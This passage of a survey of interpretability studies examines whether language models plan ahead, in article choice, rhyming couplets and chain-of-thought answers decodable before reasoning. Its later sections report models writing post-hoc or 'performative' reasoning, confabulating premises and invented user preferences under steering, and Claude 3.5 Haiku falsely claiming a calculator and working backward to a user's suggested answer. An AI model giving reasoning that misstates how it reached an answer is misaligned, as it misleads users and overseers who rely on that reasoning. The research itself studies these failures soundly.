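A model might store "an accountant" as a single item that takes two tokens to write, in which case there would be only one choice and no need to plan "an" around "accountant". Models do seem to store some sequences this way. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that in Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, probes have trouble identifying the separate tokens of a word like "northeastern" or a name like "Eiffel Tower" once the model reaches the last one. This suggests that the model has combined the tokens into one item.

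Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same kind of planning occurs in "there is 1 dog left", where a stored unit is much less plausible. The number comes from a subtraction in the prompt, which supports their reply, but it is not conclusive because "is" and "1" are also neighbours and "there is 1" is a common phrase.

Their other experiments offer stronger evidence against the article and noun being stored as one unit. If "an accountant" were one unit, amplifying its features should produce the article as well as the noun, but in the children's stories it seldom did. The researchers also forced models to begin with the wrong article. The best models still produced the expected noun 30 to 40 percent of the time, so the noun can appear without its usual article.

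Kim and Lee found similar evidence using made-up words. They created 500 artificial token vectors, put each into a Chinese sentence as the thing somebody saw, and had the models translate the sentence into English. Changing only the sound component of the vector switched the models' article from "a" to "an". The models could not have memorized which article goes with these words, because the words did not exist during training. This shows that models can fit an article to an unfamiliar word, but since the word was already in the Chinese sentence, it doesn't show that they came up with the word themselves.

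### A reason for a word

In the clearest cases, then, the reason for "an" exists before the model writes the word. The activations at "is", which every continuation shares, include a representation of the noun, and removing that representation makes "an" less likely. In the guessing game, by contrast, nothing had been shown to connect a cat with the earlier "yes".

Even so, the noun may not be settled. "Auditor" also fits the description and takes "an", so regenerating the text after the article could produce either noun. If the activations at "is" supported both, both would have contributed to the choice of "an". The earlier word can also influence the later one. When Hanna and Ameisen gave the larger Qwen-3 models "is" where the sum called for "are", the models tended to answer "1", fitting the number to the verb. An article sampled by chance could similarly affect the noun.

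Asking the character why it said "an" would not be a reliable check. Kim and Lee asked their models whether the made-up words began with a vowel sound. Changing the sound component had reliably changed the article, but it had only a weak and inconsistent effect on these answers.

The reason is also very limited, because it connects one word with another by a rule of English. Suppose the travel adviser tells the user that Lisbon has "an advantage". The model may well have written "an" because "advantage" was coming, but that would be equally true whether the adviser was sincere or paid by a hotel to recommend the city. This reason explains the choice of article but not why the adviser wanted to praise Lisbon.

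## Rhymes prepared before the line begins

To choose "an" for "accountant", a model needs information about the next word. A rhyming couplet is two lines of verse that end in the same sound, and when the model starts the second line, the rhyming word may be seven or eight words away. The model could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could have a rhyming word ready at the line break and choose the words in between to lead to it. The finished couplet may look the same either way, so researchers have looked for the difference in the model's activations.

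### The starving rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Under greedy decoding, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers traced "rabbit" back through an attribution graph, they found important features at the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to improvise, with features for rhyme and meaning combining to favour "rabbit" just before the model wrote it.

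According to the graph, features at "it", the end of the first line, activate features for rhymes with "it" and "eet" sounds. These rhyme features activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the features for these candidates feed into others that promote "rabbit".

The researchers then tested the graph on the network itself by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting a "green" feature found in another poem. They intervened at one token position at a time and measured how the probabilities for the last word changed. Only the intervention at the line break had an effect. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" elsewhere could hardly have mattered, because those features are active only at the line break. But injecting "green" elsewhere had no effect either, which suggests that the model takes the planned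 word from that one position.

To find out whether the planned word influenced the middle of the line as well as the end, Lindsey and colleagues computed a separate graph for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced the comparison with a phrase that leads to "habit". Maar and colleagues quote the resulting line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features therefore meet both conditions for planning, since they help produce both the last word and a word leading up to it.

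To test this on other poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems and let the model write the whole second line. The line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the model had originally written about "the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both lines make sense, although neither rhymes with "light". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may have included close substitutes.

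The 70 percent measures how well the model follows an injected signal, not how often it prepares a rhyme by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They say their replacement model may have missed the features in the other half, or the language model may not always plan.

### Two endings at once

At the line break, the model represented both "rabbit" and "habit". It had narrowed the possible endings without settling on one. The couplet came from greedy decoding, so it does not show how often random sampling would have produced "habit".

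Some invented numbers show how a word in the middle of the line can then decide the matter. Suppose that 60 percent of the second lines the model might sample end in "rabbit" and 40 percent in "habit". Suppose also that "His hunger was" continues with "like" in 70 percent of the "rabbit" lines but in only 10 percent of the "habit" lines. Once the model has written "like", the probability that the line ends in "rabbit" is

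$$P(\text{rabbit} \mid \text{like}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.42}{0.46} \approx 0.91$$

If the model writes any other word there, the probability of "rabbit" falls to one third (0.18/0.54). So a single random draw can make "rabbit" almost certain or make "habit" the more likely ending.

The suppression experiment shows that the planned word "rabbit" helped to cause the word "like" earlier in the line. The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, before the model had written either word, and "like" disappeared. "Like" probably made "rabbit" more likely in turn. Sampling alone shows only that the two words tend to occur together. A model that plans nothing could produce the same numbers if "rabbit" were simply a likely ending for "like a starving".

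### Changing the rhyme in 23 open models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Maar and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in the 23 open models they also used for their questions about nouns. They chose ten rhyme families, groups of words with the same ending sound, such as "king" and "ring". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family.

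They built the steering vectors as in their other experiment, but from pairs of rhyme families, and added them at either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For each family, they then took 20 test lines and sampled a second line 50 times for each.

Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as a correct rhyme does without steering. It appeared much less often only in the models that rhyme worst. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it was slightly weaker than at the last word.

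Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

An earlier word may change without preparing for the rhyme, so Maar and colleagues devised a test. In one of their couplets, the first line ends in "brick" and the second is "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They gave the model only "And stood for years, enduring every" and had it supply the last word again. Nothing in that text requires a rhyme with "brick". If the model still tends to choose one, the earlier words in the line must make that rhyme more likely.

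In all 23 models, the original rhyme family came back more often than the other families. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

The subject of a poem could explain part of this. A first line about a storm that ends in "pain" may lead to a second line about bad weather, where "rain" fits the subject as well as the sound. The steering results make this explanation less likely, because the first line stays the same while the rhyme changes. They don't rule it out, because lines that end in "rain" or "pain" may differ from other lines in subject, and the steering vector would include that difference.

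The vector mainly changes the rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues also tried to steer two models towards either "night" or "light", which belong to the same rhyme family. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for one specific word may appear only in larger models. So for most of these models, there is good evidence that they prepare for some rhyme with "brick", but not that they prepare for "trick" specifically.

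Maar and colleagues also examined how the rhyme influences the words of the second line in Gemma 2 9B. Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute their own queries, keys and values in parallel. In four couplets, they patched the outputs of two heads from a steered run into an unsteered one. This reproduced 59 to 93 percent of steering's effect on the next token. The two heads attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but they have a real effect only at certain tokens, usually late in the line. The rhyme may therefore have little influence on the line's opening words.

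### A rhyme retrieved halfway through the line

Hanna and Ameisen are more sceptical about planning in the Qwen-3 models. They had these models complete couplets from 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time, or about 80 percent if matching vowels count, as in "craze" and "page". Hanna and Ameisen then computed attribution graphs for the rhyming words in up to 100 successful couplets per model.

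In the larger models, the graphs show that preparation for the rhyme starts late. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", and it began this second line with little preparation. About halfway through, features that respond to the approaching end of a line became active. These directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought features for the sound of "stayed" into the second line, where they remained active until the model wrote the rhyme.

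Just after the second line began, the researchers checked this by amplifying the features for an approaching line end. In all but the smallest model, a rhyme then appeared more than two tokens too early. Sometimes the model kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those of a different rhyme at seven times their original strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, which Hanna and Ameisen count as forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, so they asked whether the new words suited the new rhyme any better.

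Suppose the first line ends in "stayed" and, under steering, the model writes a second line ending in "night". The researchers remove "night" and have the model finish the couplet again without steering. If the model had written the second line to lead up to "night", ending it with a rhyme for "stayed" should be hard. The models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60 percent of cases. For the largest model, that is about as often as it normally rhymes.

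When the test was repeated with the steering left on, the models reached the new rhyme equally often whether the middle of the line came from the steered run or the original one. This suggests that the models under steering had not chosen the middle words to prepare for the new rhyme.

When given the words they had originally written, the models returned to the original rhyme almost 100 percent of the time, so the steered words may have interfered with that rhyme to some extent. But the figure is artificially high because Hanna and Ameisen selected couplets that the models had rhymed successfully. A model that once completed those exact words with a rhyme will almost certainly do so again.

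These results are compatible with those of Maar and colleagues, whose 23 models included Qwen-3 models. In the Qwen-3 test, the first line stays in the prompt, so the model can still retrieve the sound of "stayed" when it chooses the last word. The other test removes the first line and measures a weaker tendency. A line might lead towards "night" more often than chance and still end in "laid" once "stayed" is back in the prompt.

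Hanna and Ameisen did find some planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word was active before the phrase containing it, such as a feature for "night" before "in the night". When they amplified such features while models continued children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase containing the word, such as "had a recurring dream". The effect depended on how strongly they amplified the feature.

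They suggest that ordinary training does little to teach a model to plan further ahead. During training, the model predicts each word of a text someone else wrote. The text supplies the right preceding words even where the model would have chosen badly, so the model never has to finish a line it has prepared poorly.

### What the line break contains and what the model uses

A model may encode the rhyme at the line break without using it there. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested for this in 14 open models from the Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

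They first trained a probe to predict the last word of a couplet's second line from the activation at the line break, eight tokens earlier on average. They used 1,000 couplets for training and 200 others for testing. In the largest model of each family, the probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first token of the second line, even though that token is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma 3, the difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each word is.

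This could mean the model prepares the rhyme at the line break. But Ma and Rui point out that attention there may simply collect information about the preceding word, without any later step using it. They used activation patching to find out which was true.

They wrote five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They patched activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". One successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear". Since the two words mean nearly the same thing, a difference in meaning can hardly explain the change in rhyme.

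The table gives the percentage of second lines that took the new rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

In the ten other models, patching at the line break produced the new rhyme in at most 7 percent of lines. The rhyme can be decoded at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma 3 27B relies on the information there. The other two largest models still get the rhyme from the word "fright" while they write the second line.

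Patching one layer at a time revealed what Ma and Rui call a handoff in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. In the early layers, patching the last word changes the rhyme, but patching the line break does not. Around layer 30 this reverses. The effect at the line break peaks at layer 33, where 63 percent of the second lines take the new rhyme (95 percent confidence interval 48 to 78 percent).

A natural reading is that the model copies the rhyme from "fright" to the line break. Before layer 30, the line break has no copy yet, so the model passes on a new rhyme placed at "fright". After layer 30, the model uses the copy to write what follows, so a change to the original comes too late to affect the line.

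The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, and their rates in layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 percent. A second experiment with steering vectors used far more data and showed the same handoff, with the new rhyme appearing in 85 to 95 percent of lines. Maar and colleagues had also steered Gemma 3 27B at the line break. They did the same with Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, so a model does not need 27 billion parameters to use the line break this way.

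Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of the copying. Ma and Rui found them by ranking heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. The top three attend to almost nothing else. Patching a single head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none, but patching all five produced the new rhyme in 46 percent of lines.

A stricter experiment isolated the five heads' effect. The researchers ran the "fright" prompt with only the activation at the last word replaced by the one for "fear", and recorded the five heads' outputs to the line break. They then inserted just those outputs into an otherwise unchanged "fright" run. The new rhyme appeared in 57 percent of lines, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

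The copy is not the model's only source for the rhyme. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the last word or the line break in Gemma 3 27B, the model still rhymed well. It failed only when they blocked both. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model normally reads its copy or responds to it only when a researcher puts a foreign activation there.

### Commitment just before the rhyme

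In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) set out to replicate the Claude study with two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean that a model commits to a decision in its early layers, attention heads sustain it, and no later layer corrects it.

One prompt is a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about" and whose fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for the "about" rhyme and injected one for "around" at each of 31 positions in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million for the first 30 positions and rose to 46 percent for the last.

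In Jacopin's test, the intervention worked only at the position immediately before the rhyming word, where the feature only has to influence the next token. That is too late to show forward planning, which concerns words further ahead. The intervention also worked at only one position in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that position was different, as a July 2026 revision of Jacopin's paper acknowledges. The revision also reports that the same intervention has no effect at the line break in the models Jacopin tested. Even at the effective position, strong results were rare. In Gemma, only 9 of 136 combinations of prompt and injected word raised the word's probability to 10 percent or more.

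"Early" here refers to layers, not to words. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, rhyming words appear as candidates around layer 14 and persist to the output. When Jacopin injected a conflicting feature in the last few layers, the model's choice did not change. Jacopin concedes that networks of this type may generally be slow to reverse a strong preference, which would explain the result without a special mechanism.

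The finding is therefore about how the model processes a single token. It cannot show that the model wrote the fourth line to reach a rhyme, because the prompt supplied every word of that line except the last.

Jacopin also tried six other methods on Gemma 2 2B, including steering vectors and activation patching, and none produced the intended rhyme. These results differ from those of Maar and colleagues, who steered 23 models, partly because the two studies defined success differently. Jacopin required one particular word to become the most probable, while Maar and colleagues accepted any word with the right sound. They also steered at the end of the preceding line, whereas Jacopin intervened just before the rhyming word.

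### Was the middle of the line written for its end?

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from testing different models. Gemma 3 27B uses the line break and Llama 3.1 70B does not, so size alone can't explain the difference, and nobody has yet identified what does. The rest comes from researchers meaning different things by a "plan". Lindsey and colleagues found representations of particular words, while Maar and colleagues mostly changed a sound. Ma and Rui looked for a place where the model keeps the rhyme, and Hanna and Ameisen asked whether the middle of the line suits the new rhyme better than the old one.

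Only some of these results are evidence about how a model writes the middle of the line. A model that never uses the line break may still prepare for its rhyme, because each word of the second line can draw on "fright" directly. Maar and colleagues found that such models write lines that lead towards the rhyme. A model could also copy the rhyme to the line break but use it only to choose the last word. Ma and Rui's patching does not rule this out, because they counted rhymes and their listed prompts already included the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that".

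The kind of plan also affects what can explain a word in the middle of a line. In the couplet about the brick house, the model may have written "enduring every" because the line had to rhyme with "brick". That explanation refers to a word already in the text, and it would hold whether the line ended in "trick" or "stick". In the other couplet, the model wrote "like" because of "rabbit", a word it had not yet written and might never write.

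This explanation holds however the line ends. Suppose a researcher regenerates the text after "like" and one run gives "His hunger was like a bad habit". Even in that run, the "rabbit" features were active at the line break and helped to produce "like". The model had not settled on "rabbit", but the prefix had already fixed its reason for writing "like".

But nothing in the experiment connects the words before the rhyme with one ending rather than the other. Both versions of the line begin with "His hunger was", which suits "rabbit" and "habit" equally well. Similarly, the travel adviser's remark about evenings suits both Lisbon and Oslo.

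## Conclusions that precede the written reasoning

Many models write step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought, before their final answer. If a researcher can read the answer from the model's activations before the first step, the steps may not be the reasons for it. A poet can pick a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it without making the line worse, but the order matters more when a model explains an answer, because readers will assume the explanation shows how the model reached it.

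Early tests of this used the model's written output rather than its activations. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the written reasoning, such as by adding a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the written steps in some tasks and little in others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models wrote less faithful reasoning, which was a poorer guide to how they reached their answers. Such tests can show that an answer did not depend on the written steps, but not what produced it instead.

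### Reading the answer before the first step

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked for the answer in the activations of five small open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers asked four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a historical statement contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a social behaviour is acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activation at the colon, before the model had written anything.

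Their probe is a difference of means. For each task they took 500 examples, averaged the activations in those where the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and subtracted one average from the other. They then scored each new activation $x$ by the cosine of its angle to the result:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}, \qquad s(x) = \cos(x, w) = \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

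Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for yes and (1, 3) for no. Then $w$ is (2, −2). A new activation of (4, 1) points roughly the same way as $w$ and scores 0.51, which suggests a yes, while (1, 4) scores −0.51, which suggests a no.

The table shows how well these scores separated the two answers on 500 new examples per task. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation.

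| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social behaviour | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sport | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logic | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

The probe predicted the model's mistakes too, so it cannot simply be picking up the correct answer. Gemma 2 2B got only 77 percent of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, yet the probe separated its answers almost perfectly. The probe also does not depend on the letters "A" and "B", because the researchers shuffled the order of the answer options.

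Logic is the exception. Cox and colleagues suggest that models work out these answers while they write, which fits the results for Gemma 2 9B. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 65 to 90 percent on logic but made almost no difference on anachronisms. The explanation fits the differences between models less well. Gemma 2 9B gained more from reasoning on logic than any other model, yet its logic answers were the easiest to predict beforehand. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict.

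The researchers also took 50 correct answers for each combination of model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most a fifth of the answers changed. When they instead replaced the reasoning with a mistaken argument for the opposite answer, more than half of the anachronism answers changed in every model. So the models could answer these questions without their reasoning, but an answer that is readable at the colon is not yet settled, because contrary reasoning can still change it.

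These models were trained to follow instructions, but not specifically to reason at length. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that were, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as they decided whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the models had written any reasoning, a linear probe separated the two decisions with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on two sets of test requests.

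The probe performed worse about 5 percent of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly perfect performance by the end. Its readings of the model's decision at the start and at the end agreed more than 80 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the model may have changed its decision while reasoning, or the first reading may have been wrong.

### Steering the answer and watching the reasoning

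To test whether the direction they had identified affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations while the models wrote, pushing each model towards the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly. This often worked, and it always changed more answers than an equally strong push in a random direction at right angles to the first. Random pushes still changed up to about half the answers, as would be expected if a strong push makes a model choose between yes and no at random. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where random pushes changed fewer answers.

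Steering changed the written reasoning in two main ways. In some cases the model invented a false premise from which the wrong answer followed, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. For example, one model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi shooting a free throw, which is a basketball term. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion did not follow from them. As the steering grew stronger, more of the reasoning was both false and illogical. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the reasoning into these categories.

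The model wrote the confabulated premises well before its answer, which suggests that the vector changes more than the final word. But the researchers added the vector at every token after the prompt, including the answer's. Some answers may therefore have changed because the vector directly made "yes" or "no" more likely at the end, particularly where the premises remained true. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave open whether they altered an answer the model had already formed. They also had little success changing the answers of the one model they tried that was trained to reason at length.

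Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the decisions of such models by adding or subtracting a steering vector throughout generation. They built the vector from the activations before the two kinds of decision. They report that 7 to 79 percent of decisions flipped, depending on the model and the test. The table gives the percentages for their strongest steering, each based on 100 requests.

| Model and test set | Tool call removed | Tool call added |
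|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

As a check, the researchers steered with a vector of similar strength from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decision flipped, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. The effect is far from complete, however, since GLM-Z1-9B still called the tool in 89 of 100 When2Call requests when they steered it against doing so.

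One request was to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasoned that the tool could not play music and told the user so. With steering towards a tool call, it again noted that the tool only adjusts the volume, but then concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100.

Two language models compared steered and unsteered reasoning and sorted the differences into six categories. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on the category for 58 cases in which steering had added a tool call. In 53 of these, the model had invented a fact, a default setting or a user preference to justify the call, and in the other five it had mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. They also agreed on 27 cases in which steering had removed a call. None of these involved invention, and in 18 the model mainly hedged and repeated itself at greater length.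 For instance, when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, it questioned whether it also needed the name of the state, then asked the user for more information. The finding that reasoning rationalises a flipped decision is therefore strongest for added calls.

The written reasoning may also help flip the decision. Steering flipped fewer of Qwen3-4B's decisions when its reasoning was switched off. The rate fell from 49 to 18 percent for removed calls on When2Call, and from 62 to 29 percent for added ones. The vector may bias the reasoning steps, which the model then follows to the new decision. Or the longer text may give the researchers more tokens at which to add the vector.

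### When the answer stops changing

An answer may also become fixed partway through the reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for that moment by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence. They added a marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, then recorded what the model answered. A reasoning text of $n$ sentences gives a series of answers $A_0, A_1, \ldots, A_n$, where $A_0$ comes before any reasoning. If the series is C, C, B, D, D, D, the answer last changed after the third sentence, and the final two sentences made no difference to it.

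Across all tasks, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32 percent of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning on average. These averages combine very different tasks. When the model had to choose a tool, its answer stayed the same in 99 percent of queries, which is consistent with what Esakkiraja and colleagues found. Its answer stayed the same for 67 percent of multiple-choice questions and 24 percent of mathematical problems with a numerical answer. These percentages leave out brief changes that the model soon reversed, which typically happened several times per question on multiple-choice and mathematical tasks.

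Datta and colleagues measured behaviour, so their results do not show what the activations contained. Demanding an answer also adds new text, which, like the request to name the object in the guessing game, may make the model produce an answer it would not otherwise have formed yet. The series records the answer the model would give at each point if it had to stop there.

A model that gives the same answer throughout may still be becoming more confident of it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, therefore recorded confidence as well. They interrupted three open models after each sentence and took $p_i$, the probability of the most likely answer after sentence $i$, judged by its first token. They then looked for the sentence with the largest increase:

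$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \Delta_i$$

The commitment boundary is the sentence that most increases the model's confidence in its final answer. If the confidence after successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the fourth sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer usually emerged suddenly. Before the boundary, the model was sometimes confident of a different answer and then revised it. After the boundary, the model often kept hedging and rechecking, but the final answer remained the one it was most confident in.

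Google's Gemma 4 26B often reached the boundary after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. Scalena and colleagues excluded every question a model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the early steps did contribute something in these cases.

They tested this on gpt-oss-20b by changing numbers in its solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they altered a fifth of the numbers up to the boundary and had the model answer from that part alone, it kept its original answer in 61 percent of runs. When they left that part intact and altered a fifth of the numbers after it, it kept the answer in 95 percent. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27 and 72 percent.

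The steps before the boundary clearly matter more, but Scalena and colleagues go too far in concluding that the later ones have little or no influence. Altering half the numbers after the boundary changed the answer in more than a quarter of runs, even though the model still had the intact reasoning from before it. The later steps normally leave the answer unchanged but can change it if they contain errors. The researchers caution that the later text may also have uses their method does not measure, such as supporting the next turn of a conversation.

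### Easy and hard questions

How early an answer appears depends partly on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They compared results on MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly require recall, with results on GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions need several steps.

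Boppana and colleagues predicted a model's final answer at successive points in its reasoning in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations up to that point, made the model answer immediately, and had another language model, the monitor, read only the text so far and judge whether it indicated an answer. If the probe is accurate from the beginning but the monitor becomes accurate only gradually, the model has information about its answer that it has not written down, and they call such reasoning performative.

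On the recall questions, the probe predicted the model's final answer more accurately than the monitor did from the start. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe had predicted the same option with over 90 percent confidence since before the first step. On the harder questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

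The researchers measured this by comparing how fast the probe and the monitor improved during the reasoning. A difference near zero means that the answer became readable in the written text about as fast as it did inside the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so even its reasoning about hard questions was partly performative.

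Difficulty also depends on the model. A small model may need to reason through a question that a large one answers from memory. On the recall questions, the probe could read the answer earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller models trained on its output. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

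Boppana and colleagues also examined moments when a model appears to reconsider, backtrack or suddenly realise something. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90 percent throughout. Such moments made up 2.0 percent of the steps in these responses and 4.5 percent in the others. This suggests that written doubt often accompanies a real change inside the model. The claim that it occurs "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts is too strong for these figures. The researchers found no consistent pattern in whether the doubt appeared before or after the internal change.

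In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), Xu, Yu and colleagues report contrary evidence. They trained probes on 12 tasks and found that precise answers mostly became readable only in the last step or two. When a model had to say whether a given digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50 percent as the model went through the sequence and exceeded 90 percent only once it had counted the last digit. When the model had to say whether a chain of links connects two points, the answer became readable once it had written out a complete path or loop. Simpler tasks did show an early signal, which Xu and colleagues describe as a rough impression of the answer, not the result of working through the steps in advance.

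Differences in task difficulty explain much of the disagreement between these results. Without written reasoning, the models did little better than chance at counting digits or tracing links. They needed the text to work out the answer, so a probe could not find it early. A model can answer a recall question in one pass through the network, so the answer can be present before it writes the first word. The logic questions that Cox and colleagues used fall between the two in difficulty.

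Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model's family than on the difficulty of the task. Part of this difference may come from how long a model keeps writing once it has an answer. If two models both reach an answer at sentence 20, but one stops at sentence 21 and the other keeps checking until sentence 40, the same event comes near the end of one text and halfway through the other. Xu and colleagues ran many of their tests on a model they had trained specifically for these tasks. It wrote roughly 1,000 characters per problem, while Qwen3 models wrote over 10,000. But they report a similar trend in Qwen3-32B, so length cannot account for the whole difference.

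The probes also differ. Xu and colleagues read one activation at a time, while Boppana and colleagues let their probe combine activations from the whole text so far. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single activations performed near chance. A method that reads only the current position may miss an answer that the model stored earlier and can still retrieve through attention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that the opposite error is also possible, since a probe may read the candidate that the model is about to write rather than its decision.

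### Working backward from a suggested answer

An early answer can exist without shaping the steps that follow it. To show that it does, a researcher has to trace a particular step back to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues did this with three arithmetic problems in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In one problem, the model had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. It wrote that the root is 0.8, and the attribution graph showed that it had reached this by finding the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation. In the next problem, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out. It claimed to use a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

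The remaining problem also required the model to multiply the same cosine by 5 and round down, but the user added that he had worked the answer out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine is 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. According to the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and from the multiplication by 5 that the model had not yet written. Dividing 4 by 5 gives 0.8, which leads to the suggested answer.

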